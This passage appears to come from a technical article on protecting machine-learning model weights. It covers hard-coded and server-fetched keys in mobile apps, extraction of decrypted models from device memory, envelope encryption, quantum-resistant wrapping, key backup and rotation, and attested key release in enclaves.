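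Some newer designs use standard cryptography for the secrets as well. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) derives secret scaling factors from a random master key with HMAC-SHA256, and releases them to a user through authenticated decryption of a personal credential. A thief could not guess the master key, but may be able to estimate the factors without it if the model was derived from a public one and its weight vectors keep their original directions, by comparing the vectors' lengths in the two models.

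## Keys and decrypted models on the user's device

Researchers disguise weights because a phone or computer has to decrypt an ordinary encrypted model before running it. Many apps run their models on the user's phone, which avoids the delay of contacting a server, works without a connection and keeps private photos and recordings on the device. But the app then has to make the key available on the phone, and whoever controls the phone may be able to copy the key or the decrypted weights without guessing the key.

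What they can get depends on where the app keeps the key and where it puts the decrypted weights. The last row of the table can apply alongside any other row.

| Arrangement | Someone who has only the app's files | Someone who controls the phone |
|---|---|---|
| The program contains the key | Can find the key | Can find the key |
| The app fetches the key from a server | Has to search for the key | May be able to copy the key when it arrives |
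| Protected hardware holds the key | Has to search for the key | Can usually make the hardware use the key, but not copy it |
| The app decrypts the weights into ordinary memory | Gains nothing | May be able to copy the weights without the key |

### Keys written into the program

The simplest arrangement is a hard-coded key, which the developer writes into the app's code. The app then works without a connection, but everyone who installs it receives the key along with the encrypted model.

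*Encrypt a model*, an instruction page from the game engine maker Unity, includes sample code for encrypting a model with AES and decrypting it before use. The developer supplies the key for both steps, and the page does not cover where the finished game should store it. A game that people can play offline would probably store the key in its own files. Unity claims only that a user without the key cannot read the model from disk.

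A long key is no safer than a short one if it is stored unaltered in the program. A 100 MB program has about 100 million positions at which a 256-bit key could begin, so the key's effective strength is at most 27 bits. An RTX 4090 could test every position in about five milliseconds. A developer can defeat this search by splitting the key into pieces or calculating it from other values. But the program must still assemble the key before it can decrypt the model, and anyone who has the program can study how it does so.

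Nobody seems to have published a count of hard-coded model keys. Researchers can tell from a file's entropy that it is probably encrypted, but they have to study each app's code to learn where the key comes from. Hard-coded keys are probably not rare, since they are the easiest way to make sample code like Unity's work.

### Keys fetched when the app runs

Verma (2021), in *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models*, warns that people can find a hard-coded key by decompiling an Android app (turning it back into readable code). Verma instead keeps the encrypted model in the app and the key on a server. When the app needs the model, it identifies itself to the server, receives the key and decrypts the model in memory, without saving an unencrypted copy. On a phone with eight processor cores, decrypting a 24 MB image classifier took 1.8 seconds.

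The key in this design is a 16-character string. The sample code converts the string to bytes before passing it to AES, and ordinary letters and digits take one byte each, so AES receives a 128-bit key. Verma describes the key as 256 bits long because Java uses two bytes for each character. Sixteen random characters are still impractical to guess at 128 bits, but a meaningful phrase of that length would be weak.

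Fetching the key from a server gives the model's owner some of the control they lack over an offline search. The server can require a login, count requests and refuse suspicious ones. Someone who has copied the app's files but cannot get the key from the server has to guess it. However, a person who runs the genuine app on their own phone makes a genuine request, which puts the key in the memory of a phone they control. Since every copy of the app contains the same encrypted file, one leaked key lets anyone with a copy decrypt the model.

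Some companies that sell ready-made models to app developers check a licence before they release the key. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that app developers often shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app, so a competitor could copy the licence and use the model without attacking the encryption. The paper found 60 cases in which apps from different companies shared a licence. In one case, twelve companies used the same licence, which suggests that some of them had not paid. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

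### Keys in protected hardware

Many phones have a protected part of the processor, or a separate chip, that can use a key without revealing it to the rest of the phone. Samsung's Knox platform, for example, offers app developers encryption for their models. If the hardware works as intended, even the phone's owner cannot copy the key.

Storing the key in the protected part of the phone's hardware protects the key but not necessarily the model. If the hardware decrypts the file and passes the decrypted weights to an ordinary app, they are as exposed as they would be with a hard-coded key. To avoid this, the phone would have to run the model inside the protected part too. That was difficult for the apps in Sun and colleagues' study, because 54% of those with models used the phone's graphics processor to run faster, and software in the protected part could not easily use it.

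### Apple's Core ML encryption

Core ML, Apple's system for running models in iPhone apps, offers encryption that makes the key unusually hard to copy. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes the process, based on a study of Apple's software and an encrypted model. Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, compiles the model into a form suited to Apple's processors, encrypts it and uploads the key to Apple. The encrypted model reaches the phone inside the app or as a separate download. When the user first opens the app, the phone fetches the key from Apple's server and stores it in a signed form for later use.

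Pastuszak examined the file that holds the key and concluded that Apple uses AES-128. He also noticed that Apple treats the first 80 bytes of the model differently from the rest, and worked out how. That extra step would hardly delay a key search, because anyone who studies the format can reproduce it.

He did not recover the key. FairPlay, Apple's copy-control system, downloads the key and decrypts the file, and Apple has disguised FairPlay's code so heavily that he could not follow how it requests or stores keys. He could not decrypt the file by guessing the key either, because searching for a random 128-bit key is infeasible.

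He still used the model by attaching a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a running program, to the app. This let him give the model his own inputs and read its predictions. The app had already obtained the key legitimately, and FairPlay decrypted the model as it would for any user. Pastuszak calls the approach "ugly", but it lets other people use an encrypted Core ML model without its developer's permission.

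Using a model this way is less valuable than having its weights, because the user needs a working copy of the app and cannot easily fine-tune the model or move it to a server. But no company server counts the requests, so the user can ask the model as many questions as they like and use the answers to train another model to imitate it.

Pastuszak does not report copying the decrypted weights from memory, so his work does not show whether someone with more time could. This is one consultant's analysis of a system that Apple can change. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that Apple's protection kept the key from a skilled person who had the encrypted file and control of a running app.

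### Weights in memory

An attacker who can read an app's memory may not need the key. *SoK*, a review by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) of attacks on models in phones and other small devices, separates attackers who have only an app's files from those who can also read the device's memory. The second group can wait for the app to decrypt the model and then read it from memory, however long the key is and however many times the developer has encrypted the file.

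The 2021 USENIX Security study by Sun and colleagues is the best-known measurement of how often this works. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unprotected, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. The other 59% had at least one file that the researchers classified as an encrypted model because its entropy was close to the maximum of eight bits per byte. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models used encryption, compared with 66% on the larger Chinese store.

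The researchers then tried to copy decrypted models from 82 apps with simple, widely available tools. They got the model to run in only 29 of them. Many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account, and some of the others would not install or work with the tools. The researchers obtained a decrypted copy from 18 of those 29 apps, which is 62%, although the paper gives 66% and the slides for Sun and colleagues' talk give two thirds.

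Neither figure is a good estimate for encrypted apps in general. The researchers chose popular models and prioritized apps that looked easy, with a two-hour limit for each, which probably raised the success rate. But they also deliberately used simple methods, and a more skilled attacker might have copied some of the 11 models they missed. The result shows that encryption often failed against a person with modest skills and their own phone.

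Apps also tended to leave the decrypted model in memory for longer than necessary. The paper describes 15 of the copied models individually, and in 12 cases the app had not erased the decrypted copy before freeing the memory. Erasing it promptly would have left less time for somebody to copy it. But the processor needs the weights whenever the model runs, so erasing copies cannot remove the exposure entirely.

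A second layer of encryption didn't help either. A personal loan app encrypted its models one by one, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file too. The researchers still found the plain models in memory, because the app had removed both layers. Another developer encrypted both the model and the program that ran it, with the same result.

The 18 copied models affected 347 apps, because many developers had bought the same ones. One encrypted model, which checks that a camera is looking at a living person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. The researchers identified shared models by comparing fingerprints of the encrypted files. Identical encrypted files almost certainly have the same key, so anyone who obtained the key or the weights from the least careful of the 81 developers would have the model the other 80 used.

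Such a leak can affect people other than the model's owner. Banks and lenders use these models to check that an applicant is really present, and someone who has the weights can privately test which fake images pass the check.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies about the models they had found, and five replied. One did not know that its unprotected models could leak, and another did not know what harm a leak might do. Two knew about the problem but had no practical solution, and one of them was waiting for hardware that could protect its models. The fifth, whose encrypted models the researchers had copied, began looking for better protection.

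### What later studies add

Later studies copied or used more encrypted models, also without searching for keys. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, examined 62,583 apps and collected 245 different models, 60 of them encrypted. They ran the apps on real or simulated phones under their own control, as any thief could, and copied the encrypted models from memory after the apps had loaded them. The 60 include only the encrypted models they managed to extract, so the method may have failed on others.

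*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses an app's model without copying it. The tool finds the code that loads and runs the model, then calls that code with new inputs. The app decrypts the model as it would for a normal user, and often passes its own licence check too. The researchers tested 1,511 popular apps that were on Google Play in September 2021 and could use the models in 1,250 of them.

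| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Share whose models the tool could use |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, in a common format | 401 | 68% |
| In a format of the developer's own | 1,025 | 92% |
| Encrypted | 85 | 45% |

Models in unusual formats were the easiest to use, presumably because the app's code can already read them. The lower rate for encrypted models may be due to other protections in the same apps, since the tool never had to break the encryption. The sample of 85 such apps is also fairly small.

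The surveys disagree widely about how common encryption is. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, a 2019 survey, put the share of encrypted models at 19.2%. Sun and colleagues criticised its method, which counted a file as encrypted whenever standard software could not read it, even if the developer had merely used an unusual format. This distinction is probably important, because 37% of the 15,435 models that Ren and colleagues found had custom formats and only 2% were encrypted. Sun and colleagues' own results show that the share also depends on which app stores are surveyed, so no single percentage describes apps in general.

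Published success rates may also overstate how well the attacks work. Nayan and colleagues tried to reproduce a range of research projects on stealing and protecting models. Many of the projects had no public code or would not run, and some that did run performed worse on real models than the original papers reported.

### Language models on phones

These surveys provide little evidence about language models. They mostly cover apps from 2021 or earlier, whose models recognised faces, read identity cards or edited photos. The models that Sun and colleagues listed were no larger than 20 MB, whereas a language model with eight billion weights takes up about 8 GB even at one byte per weight.

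*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews published attacks on models in mobile apps up to this year. Its list of ways to steal models includes only one case involving language models, the ArrowMatch attack on disguised weights. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a proposal for running language models in a phone's protected hardware, warns that encrypted models can leak from memory, but the evidence it cites is an earlier study of apps. There is therefore good reason to expect the same weakness in language models, but few studies have measured it directly.

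One reason for the lack of cases may be that many language models small enough for a phone, such as the small versions of Google's Gemma 4, are public, so nobody needs to steal them. A private version that a company has adapted with its own data would be a more attractive target.

A language model's size would do little to stop someone copying it from memory, even if the app decrypted one part at a time and erased it before decrypting the next, so that no complete copy ever existed. A typical language model uses most of its weights for every word it produces, so nearly all of them would pass through memory again and again. The app would also have to decrypt gigabytes for each word. At the speed Verma measured, decrypting 8 GB once would take about ten minutes. Faster software would greatly reduce this time, but the repeated decryption would still slow the model and drain the battery.

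### The missing cases of key search

None of these studies reports that anyone recovered a company's model by key search. Huang and colleagues group the known methods of stealing models from phones into three kinds, none of which is key search: reading the app's files, copying or observing the model while the app runs, and inferring its structure from side effects such as power consumption.

The studies are poor evidence that developers choose strong keys. The researchers controlled the phones, and their attempts to copy a model usually either succeeded within two hours or failed. They had no reason to spend even $190 searching for a 56-bit key when the app would decrypt the model for them. They would have had the same success whether the keys were random or came from a list of common passwords.

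Thieves also have no reason to announce a successful key search. Guessing offline leaves no trace on the owner's servers, as with the stolen LastPass vaults, and a company that later found its model in a competitor's product might not be able to tell how it got there. The studies also cover only phone apps, not encrypted models stolen from a company's servers or backups. Thieves who took such models would be more likely to need a key search, because they might have no running copy to read.

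The available evidence suggests that guessing the key is seldom the easiest way to get a model out of a phone app. This does not make a weak key safe. If the app prevents a thief who has the file from reading its weights while it runs, guessing the key may become the easiest way.

### Whether strong keys are worth having

A strong key does little to protect a model from someone who controls the phone and can read the app's memory, because they can copy the decrypted weights from there. Replacing an eight-letter password with a random 256-bit key would not have protected any of the 18 models that Sun and colleagues copied.

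A thief may have only the encrypted file, taken from an old backup, an intercepted download or a copied server disk. They cannot read the memory of a machine they do not have, so they need to find the key or guess it. They may well guess a key made from a weak password, but they have no practical way to read the file if the key is 128 random bits and they cannot find it anywhere.

With a public app, however, anyone who can download the encrypted model can usually also install the app on their own phone and let it fetch the key. Huang and colleagues note that attacks on running models are practical on the attacker's own device but much harder on somebody else's. So for a free app that anyone can use, encryption mainly means that a thief must also run the app and search its memory.

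Controlling who can run the model may protect it better. Of the 59 Chinese apps that Sun and colleagues tested, 43 never ran their models for the researchers, often because registration required a local phone number or bank account. A determined thief could get both, but would then have an account that the company could trace or close. If the server releases the key only after registration, someone who has not registered has only the encrypted file, so the strength of the key matters again.

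A company can run its most valuable models only on its own servers, so that customers receive answers instead of files. A person who steals a disk or a backup then does not also gain control of the machine that decrypts the model. This protection fails if the backup also contains the key, for example because the company stored the key next to the model.

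## Creating, wrapping, storing and replacing keys

A company can safely store a key next to the model if it encrypts the key first, usually through envelope encryption. The software encrypts the model with a data key, encrypts the data key with a second key, called the wrapping key, and stores the encrypted data key with the model. A thief who copies the disk gets the encrypted model and the encrypted data key, but not the wrapping key.

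The company then has to protect the wrapping key from its creation to its destruction. NIST's main guide to this is SP 800-57, and Revision 5 of its general part came out in May 2020. Barker and Barker (2025) propose a sixth revision in *Recommendation for Key Management*, which adds quantum-resistant algorithms and a section on storing keys. Comments on the draft closed in February 2026. It was still not final in September, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, so Revision 5 is still the current version.

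The table follows a key through its life.

| Stage | Practice | Weakness it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Generate the key with a secure random number generator | A searcher can list the likely keys |
| Wrapping | Encrypt each data key under a wrapping key | A copied disk contains a usable key |
| Storage | Keep the wrapping key in a hardware security module | An intruder can copy the wrapping key |
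| Use | Check and record every request | Nobody notices misuse |
| Backup | Split a spare copy among several people | One accident destroys the only key, or one thief gets the spare |
| Replacement | Encrypt new copies under new keys | One leaked key opens every later copy |
| Destruction | Erase every copy of the old key | A later break-in opens a file stolen earlier |

Ideally, the device that will use the wrapping key also generates it, so that no person ever sees the key and no script or command history contains it. *Call for comments* (Silberg, 2026) announced in April that NIST is also revising its separate guidance on generating keys. The company should also record what each key is for. Without that record, nobody can tell years later which files would become unreadable if the company destroyed the key.

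### Envelope encryption in CryptoTensors

The CryptoTensors format applies envelope encryption to each tensor separately. To save a model, the software takes four steps:

1. It generates a random data key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with AES-256-GCM.
2. It encrypts each data key under the wrapping key, which the format calls the master key. This produces a second nonce and a second authentication tag.
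3. It writes the wrapped data keys, nonces and tags into the file's header, together with the location of the wrapping key and the rules for releasing it.
4. It signs the header with a private key.

To load the model, the software checks the signature and the rules, fetches the wrapping key, and decrypts each tensor when the program first uses it.

The header stays readable so that existing tools can find the tensors. A signature prevents someone from altering the header unnoticed, for instance by swapping the entries of two tensors, each of which would still decrypt correctly. But the loader also uses the header to find the key that checks the signature. An attacker who rewrote the header could point to their own key, so the loader must verify the key independently, for example through a certificate from an authority it already trusts.

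Encryption adds about 0.25 KB per tensor. Zhu and colleagues tested the format on Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights in 707 tensors. The file of about 65 GB grew by 178 KB, but took much longer to load. In the table, PyTorch and NumPy are general programming libraries, and Transformers and vLLM are tools for running language models.

| Software loading Qwen3-32B | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
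|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1.6 seconds | 95 seconds |
| NumPy | 41 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Transformers | 21 seconds | 108 seconds |
| vLLM | 7.6 seconds | 112 seconds |

The unencrypted time in the PyTorch result is misleading because the file was almost certainly in memory already. Each test was repeated 20 times on a machine with 512 GB of memory. Loading 65 GB in 1.6 seconds means reading about 41 GB a second, but the machine kept its files on an ordinary hard disk, which would need more than four minutes to read the file. A company loading the model from such a disk for the first time would wait several minutes with or without encryption.

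Decryption also accounts for little of the extra time. When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one 300 MB tensor in PyTorch, decryption took 13.5% of the time, copying the encrypted data took 45%, and converting the result into a Python object took 41%. At that speed, decrypting all of Qwen3-32B would take about 12 of the 95 seconds. The researchers expect to remove some of the copying, which also tripled peak memory use to about 195 GB. Once loaded, the model produced text about as fast as the unencrypted version.

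Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave part of a model unencrypted, though the format allows it. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only the private or fine-tuned parts, and found that encrypting a random 10% of the tensors added about 5% to the time taken to save the model. They did not test what a thief could do with the unencrypted 90%.

### Guessing the wrapping key

Anyone who has a CryptoTensors file can test guesses at its wrapping key, because the header contains each wrapped data key with its nonce and tag. Checking a guess against one of these tags takes two AES encryptions and a few multiplications, and doesn't involve the weights.

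The right guess decrypts all 707 data keys in Qwen3-32B. Together they contain about 181,000 random bits, but the thief doesn't have to guess any of them. The effective strength of the file is

strength of the file = the smaller of (strength of the wrapping key, strength of the data keys)

If a company makes a wrapping key by hashing one of a billion common passwords once, the file has only about 30 bits of security. If the company used the same wrapping key for all its models, one correct guess would open every model.

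Generating 32 random bytes for the wrapping key makes it infeasible to guess, whether the wrapped data keys are stored in the file or on a server. This is simpler than keeping a weak wrapping key and moving the wrapped data keys to a server. With that approach, a thief with only the file would have to guess a random 256-bit data key, but someone who copied the server's list could still try to guess the weak wrapping key. The file would also lose one of the format's main advantages, which is that it contains everything an authorised user's software needs to request access.

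### Samsung Knox and public-key wrapping

CryptoTensors uses the same secret wrapping key to encrypt data keys and to decrypt them, so every computer that encrypts a model needs that key. Samsung's Knox platform avoids this by using a pair of keys. The public key, which comes with Samsung's encryption tool, can wrap data keys but not unwrap them. The private key, which can unwrap them, goes to protected software on each phone.

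Samsung describes three levels of keys:

- The model origin key is the pair used for wrapping. Its private half starts in a hardware security module, and Samsung's server sends it to a phone once, after checking that the phone is running approved software.
- The model root key is a random key that the tool generates for each model file. The tool wraps it with the public origin key and stores it in the file.
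- The model decryption key encrypts the weights with AES-256-GCM. The tool derives it from the root key, a random salt and a fixed text, using HMAC-SHA256.

The tool also derives a second key from the root key, using a different fixed text, to authenticate the list of apps that may use the model. This prevents someone from replacing the list with a more permissive one. Large models consist of several encrypted blocks, and each block's tag covers its position, so a reordered file fails the check. CoreWeave's Tensorizer does not protect against reordering.

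The hierarchy also limits the damage when a key leaks. In Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, the protected software gives the decryption key for one model to an ordinary system service, which decrypts the weights and passes them to the phone's processors. Someone who copied that key could open only that model. A leak of the origin key would be much more dangerous. One public key has to work for many phones, so those phones must share the matching private key, and extracting it from one phone would expose every model wrapped for it.

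The wrapping itself uses a standard elliptic curve called P-256, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Let G be a public starting point and d the secret number that serves as Samsung's private key. The public key is the point Q = dG, which means G added to itself d times. To wrap a root key, the tool picks a random number r, stores R = rG in the file and calculates

rQ = rdG = dR

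The tool can calculate this point using r, and the phone can calculate it using d. Both turn it into the same AES key, which encrypts and decrypts the root key. Someone who has only Q and R would need about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer to find d or r, so this layer is about as hard to break as a random AES-128 key.

### Quantum attacks on wrapping

A large quantum computer could find the private key d from the public key Q with Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994. The algorithm uses the mathematical relation between the two keys, unlike Grover's algorithm, which searches blindly. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, whereas an ordinary computer's work to break an elliptic-curve key doubles with every two bits added to the key.

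With d, the attacker could calculate dR, unwrap the root key and derive the decryption key without having to break AES-256. The same d would open every model wrapped for that origin key.

Wrapping with a random AES key, as CryptoTensors does, leaves a quantum attacker only Grover's much slower method. But a loader may fetch the wrapping key over a connection that relies on elliptic curves, and someone who recorded that connection could decrypt it later. The format's signatures also use an elliptic curve, but replacing them is less urgent for secrecy because forging a signature later would not decrypt a file stolen today.

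FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* notes that nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can do this. But a thief can copy a wrapped model now and decrypt it if such a computer is built, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The danger may be small for a general model that will be obsolete in a few years, but a model fine-tuned on medical records could still reveal private information decades later.

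The main replacement is ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024 as FIPS 203. It is a key-encapsulation mechanism, which NIST's *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* defines as a way for two parties to establish a shared secret key over a public channel. The sender uses the recipient's public key to produce a new random secret and an encrypted copy of it, called the capsule, that only the recipient's private key can open. The software then uses AES to wrap the data key with that secret. In 2025 NIST also chose a backup, HQC, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

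A capsule at ML-KEM's middle security level is 1,088 bytes, compared with 65 or fewer for a P-256 point, but the difference is trivial in a model file. The company doesn't need to encrypt the weights again, because only the wrapping changes. Updating the devices that hold the private keys is much harder, since their hardware and protected software must support the new method.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST report by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published on 27 October, deprecates the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035; AES stays approved. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, users may continue with a deprecated method if they accept the risk, but may not protect anything new with a disallowed one. The 2030 date applies to elliptic-curve keys of every approved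 size, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, so it would include P-256.

An executive order of June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for the most sensitive US government systems, which must use quantum-resistant methods for establishing keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. These rules don't bind most private companies, but Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish their transitions by 2029. Coker also describes a hybrid that combines an old and a new method. If it is well designed, an attacker has to break both, which protects against an undiscovered flaw in the newer one.

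A company choosing a wrapping method for a new model has little reason to delay using a quantum-resistant one. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) says earlier changes of cryptographic methods took 10 to 20 years, and rewrapping keys later cannot protect copies thieves have already made.

### Hardware modules and key services

A hardware security module generates and uses keys internally, and its design prevents anyone from reading them out. To load a model, a server sends the module a wrapped data key and receives the unwrapped key. Cloud key services offer the same function over a network. They keep customers' wrapping keys, usually in such modules, and check who is making each request before answering.

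Keeping the wrapping key inside a hardware security module prevents an intruder from copying it and using it elsewhere. Someone who steals a disk or backup cannot decrypt the model without access to the module, and an administrator who leaves cannot take the key with them.

The module cannot protect the model from an intruder who can use an account approved for decryption. Suppose someone takes over a server that loads the model every morning. They can send the same request as the server, and the module will return the data key. The intruder can then decrypt a copy of the file on any computer without contacting the module again. If the file has 707 data keys, the intruder may have to send 707 requests, but so may the server when it loads the model normally, so limiting the number of requests would not help much.

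Even so, the intruder has to act while they still have access, and each request to unwrap a key leaves a record. Barker and Barker recommend recording each use of an active key. A company that notices a strange request can close the account before the intruder unwraps the keys to other models. The people who broke into LastPass, by contrast, used a key from an engineer's vault to decrypt the backup key. If a hardware module had held the backup key, they would have had to keep sending it decryption requests.

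Narrow permissions make misuse harder. A backup system needs to copy encrypted files but not to unwrap their keys, and a training server may need to wrap keys for new models but not to unwrap keys for old ones. The company can require a second person's approval for unusual requests. It can also require attestation, a signed statement from the requesting machine's hardware about the software it is running.

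In CryptoTensors, a service called the key broker releases keys when stated conditions are met. It sends the loader the wrapping key itself, so the loader can unwrap every data key in the file and in any other file that uses the same wrapping key. Keeping the broker's copy in a hardware module would not protect the copies on its customers' computers. If the broker unwrapped the data keys and returned only those, a compromised customer could still copy the model but would not have the wrapping key.

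### Backing up a key

A hardware module can fail, and if it held the only copy of a wrapping key, the company would lose every model protected by that key. The company therefore needs a backup of the key, but anyone who found a complete backup could use it without the module.

Dividing the key into pieces works badly. Suppose a company cuts a 256-bit key into four 64-bit pieces and gives one to each of four employees. If one employee loses a piece, the company has to search for the missing 64 bits. A thief who gets three pieces can find the fourth with the same search, which would cost about $67,000 on graphics cards rented at 50 cents an hour each.

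Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. To split a key s into five shares, of which any three are enough to recover it, the software picks two random numbers a and b and calculates

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The calculation uses remainders after division by a prime larger than any possible key. Each employee gets one result. Three points determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key.

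Two shares reveal nothing about the key, because for every possible key, exactly one curve of this form passes through both points. A thief with two shares still has all 2²⁵⁶ keys to try. The company can also lose two shares without losing the key. It should store each share in a different place, away from the model's backups, and test that it can recover the key, since a bad share might otherwise go unnoticed for years.

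### Replacing keys after a theft

Companies replace keys on a schedule and after a suspected leak, to limit how many files one leaked key can open. Revision 5 suggests encrypting with a symmetric wrapping key for at most two years and decrypting with it for up to three more.

A company can replace a stored model's keys in two ways. It can rewrap the data keys, which means unwrapping each one and encrypting it again under a new wrapping key. For Qwen3-32B, that means processing 707 keys of 32 bytes each, or 23 KB, and signing a new header. The company can also encrypt the weights again under new data keys. This is more work, but it might take only about four minutes for Qwen3-32B, because PyTorch loaded an encrypted copy in 95 seconds and saved one in 150 seconds in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

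Neither method changes a copy that somebody stole last year, which last year's wrapping key still opens.

| What the thief took | New wrapping key, same data keys | New data keys as well | Destroying the old keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encrypted file | No effect on the stolen copy | No effect on the stolen copy | A later leak can't open the stolen copy |
| The wrapping key | Protects files that the company rewraps | Protects files that the company encrypts again | No effect on the thief's key |
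| A data key | No protection | Protects files that the company encrypts again | No effect on the thief's key |
| The file and its wrapping key | The thief has the model | The thief has the model | The thief has the model |

New keys therefore help most when a key has leaked but the files have not. Even then, the company has to find all the old copies. If the thief has last year's wrapping key and later finds a forgotten backup from that year, the new key on the main server doesn't protect that backup. Automatic rotation in cloud key services can protect less than it appears to, because the service typically uses the new wrapping key only for new encryption requests and keeps the old one to unwrap existing data keys.

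If the thief has only the encrypted file, destroying the old key is more useful than creating a new one. If the old key was random, the thief's best chance is to break in again and find it, or to get an account that is allowed to use the module to unwrap the stolen data keys. Neither will work once the company has erased the wrapping key and any unwrapped data keys. Erasing them doesn't help if the old key was weak, because the thief can guess it whether or not the company still has a copy.

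Destroying a key too early can be as bad as losing it. Barker and Barker's draft lets a company suspend a key while it investigates a possible leak. If the key has leaked, the company must not encrypt anything new with it but may still decrypt older data under strict controls. Yet the draft also says to destroy a symmetric key that wraps stored keys as soon as a leak is suspected. A company that did this without another copy of its data keys or models would lose access to the models. The rule may be an oversight, because the draft allows a leaked private key to go on unwrapping stored keys. It is safer to restrict the old key to unwrapping, encrypt the models again under new keys, check that the new files open, and only then destroy the old key.

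To destroy a key, the company also has to erase every copy, including the shares in the safe and any copy left in a server's memory. If the wrapping key never left a hardware module except as shares, the company can list those copies and erase them. With CryptoTensors the wrapping key has also been on every computer that loaded the model, and with Knox the private origin key is on every phone that received it. The company can instruct those devices to delete the key, but it cannot be certain that all of them did.

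## Releasing keys only to verified hardware

A machine has to receive a key before it can run the model, however well the company guards its wrapping key. If that machine belongs to a cloud provider or a customer, its administrators can normally read its memory and copy the key or the weights. Requiring a login doesn't prevent this, because it verifies who is asking for the key but not what their machine will do with it.

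Chip makers offer trusted execution environments, or enclaves. An enclave is meant to hide its memory from the rest of the machine, and a feature called attestation lets outsiders check what software is running inside it. A company can use both to have a key broker send keys only to machines that run approved software inside an enclave.

### What the enclave hides and whom the owner must trust

Server enclaves now often protect a whole virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Intel's version, TDX, encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys never held by the hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP.

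Large models also need graphics processors. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects the weights in the graphics processor's memory and encrypts its connections to the main processor and other graphics processors. The graphics processor must also attest to its configuration. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for verifying facts about large models, requires the virtual machine to obtain a signed token describing that configuration before relying on the graphics processor.

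According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, the model's owner still has to trust AMD and the cryptography, and has to trust whoever houses the running server not to attack the chips physically. The owner does not have to trust the network, the storage, or the cloud employees who control the hypervisor. In most clouds the same company houses the server and runs the hypervisor, so the owner trusts it in the first role but not the second. This distinction makes some sense because far more employees probably have remote access to a server than could open it unnoticed while it runs.

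### How a broker releases a key

The Weight Custody Manifest is a recent example of attested release. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published it in September 2026 as an open standard for developers whose models run on other people's hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes an exchange that amounts to four steps:

1. The workload, meaning the software that will run the model inside the enclave, asks the broker for a challenge, which is a value that the broker accepts only once.
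2. The processor signs a report that contains the challenge, a measurement of the workload and a public transport key. The graphics processor does the same if the developer requires it.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates that link them to the chip makers, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the report is fresh. It also checks that the machine meets the developer's conditions.
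4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this workload can decrypt it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The measurement is a hash of the software, so changing one byte of the program changes the measurement completely. If m is the measurement, n the challenge and P the public transport key, the chip calculates

s = Sign(a; m, n, P)

where a is a secret attestation key that the chip maker has certified. When s is valid, m is on the approved list and n is the current challenge, the broker returns

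c = Encrypt(P; k)

where k is the model's key. The workload made the private key that matches P and keeps it inside the enclave, so the cloud provider can watch c pass over the network without learning k.

Each value in the signature prevents a different attack. Without P, an administrator could forward a genuine report but substitute their own public key, and the broker would encrypt k for them. Without n, someone who broke into a machine and found an old transport key could replay the report the chip had signed for that key. Without m, the machine's owner could run a modified program that saves the decrypted weights to disk.

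A correct measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic, recommends letting everyone involved read the program's source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The model's developer can then confirm that the measurement it approves belongs to the code it has read. The program should work with any model and contain no secrets, because anyone who has the file can study it.

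Attested release also makes it easier to make sure keys are deleted, because a company can refuse to send a key to any program whose code does not erase it. OPAQUE's standard lets a developer withdraw access later, which stops future releases, but a workload that already has the key will stop using it only if the approved program includes code to do so.

### What OPAQUE has shown

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which would help outsiders check a measurement. Nobody else seems to have published a test of the standard on real chips.

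The public demonstration is much more limited. As Pogorelec points out, it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the graphics processor. Passing them shows that the broker's rules work as written. To find out whether a particular server can keep a key secret, a developer has to test that server.

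### Who can change the broker's rules

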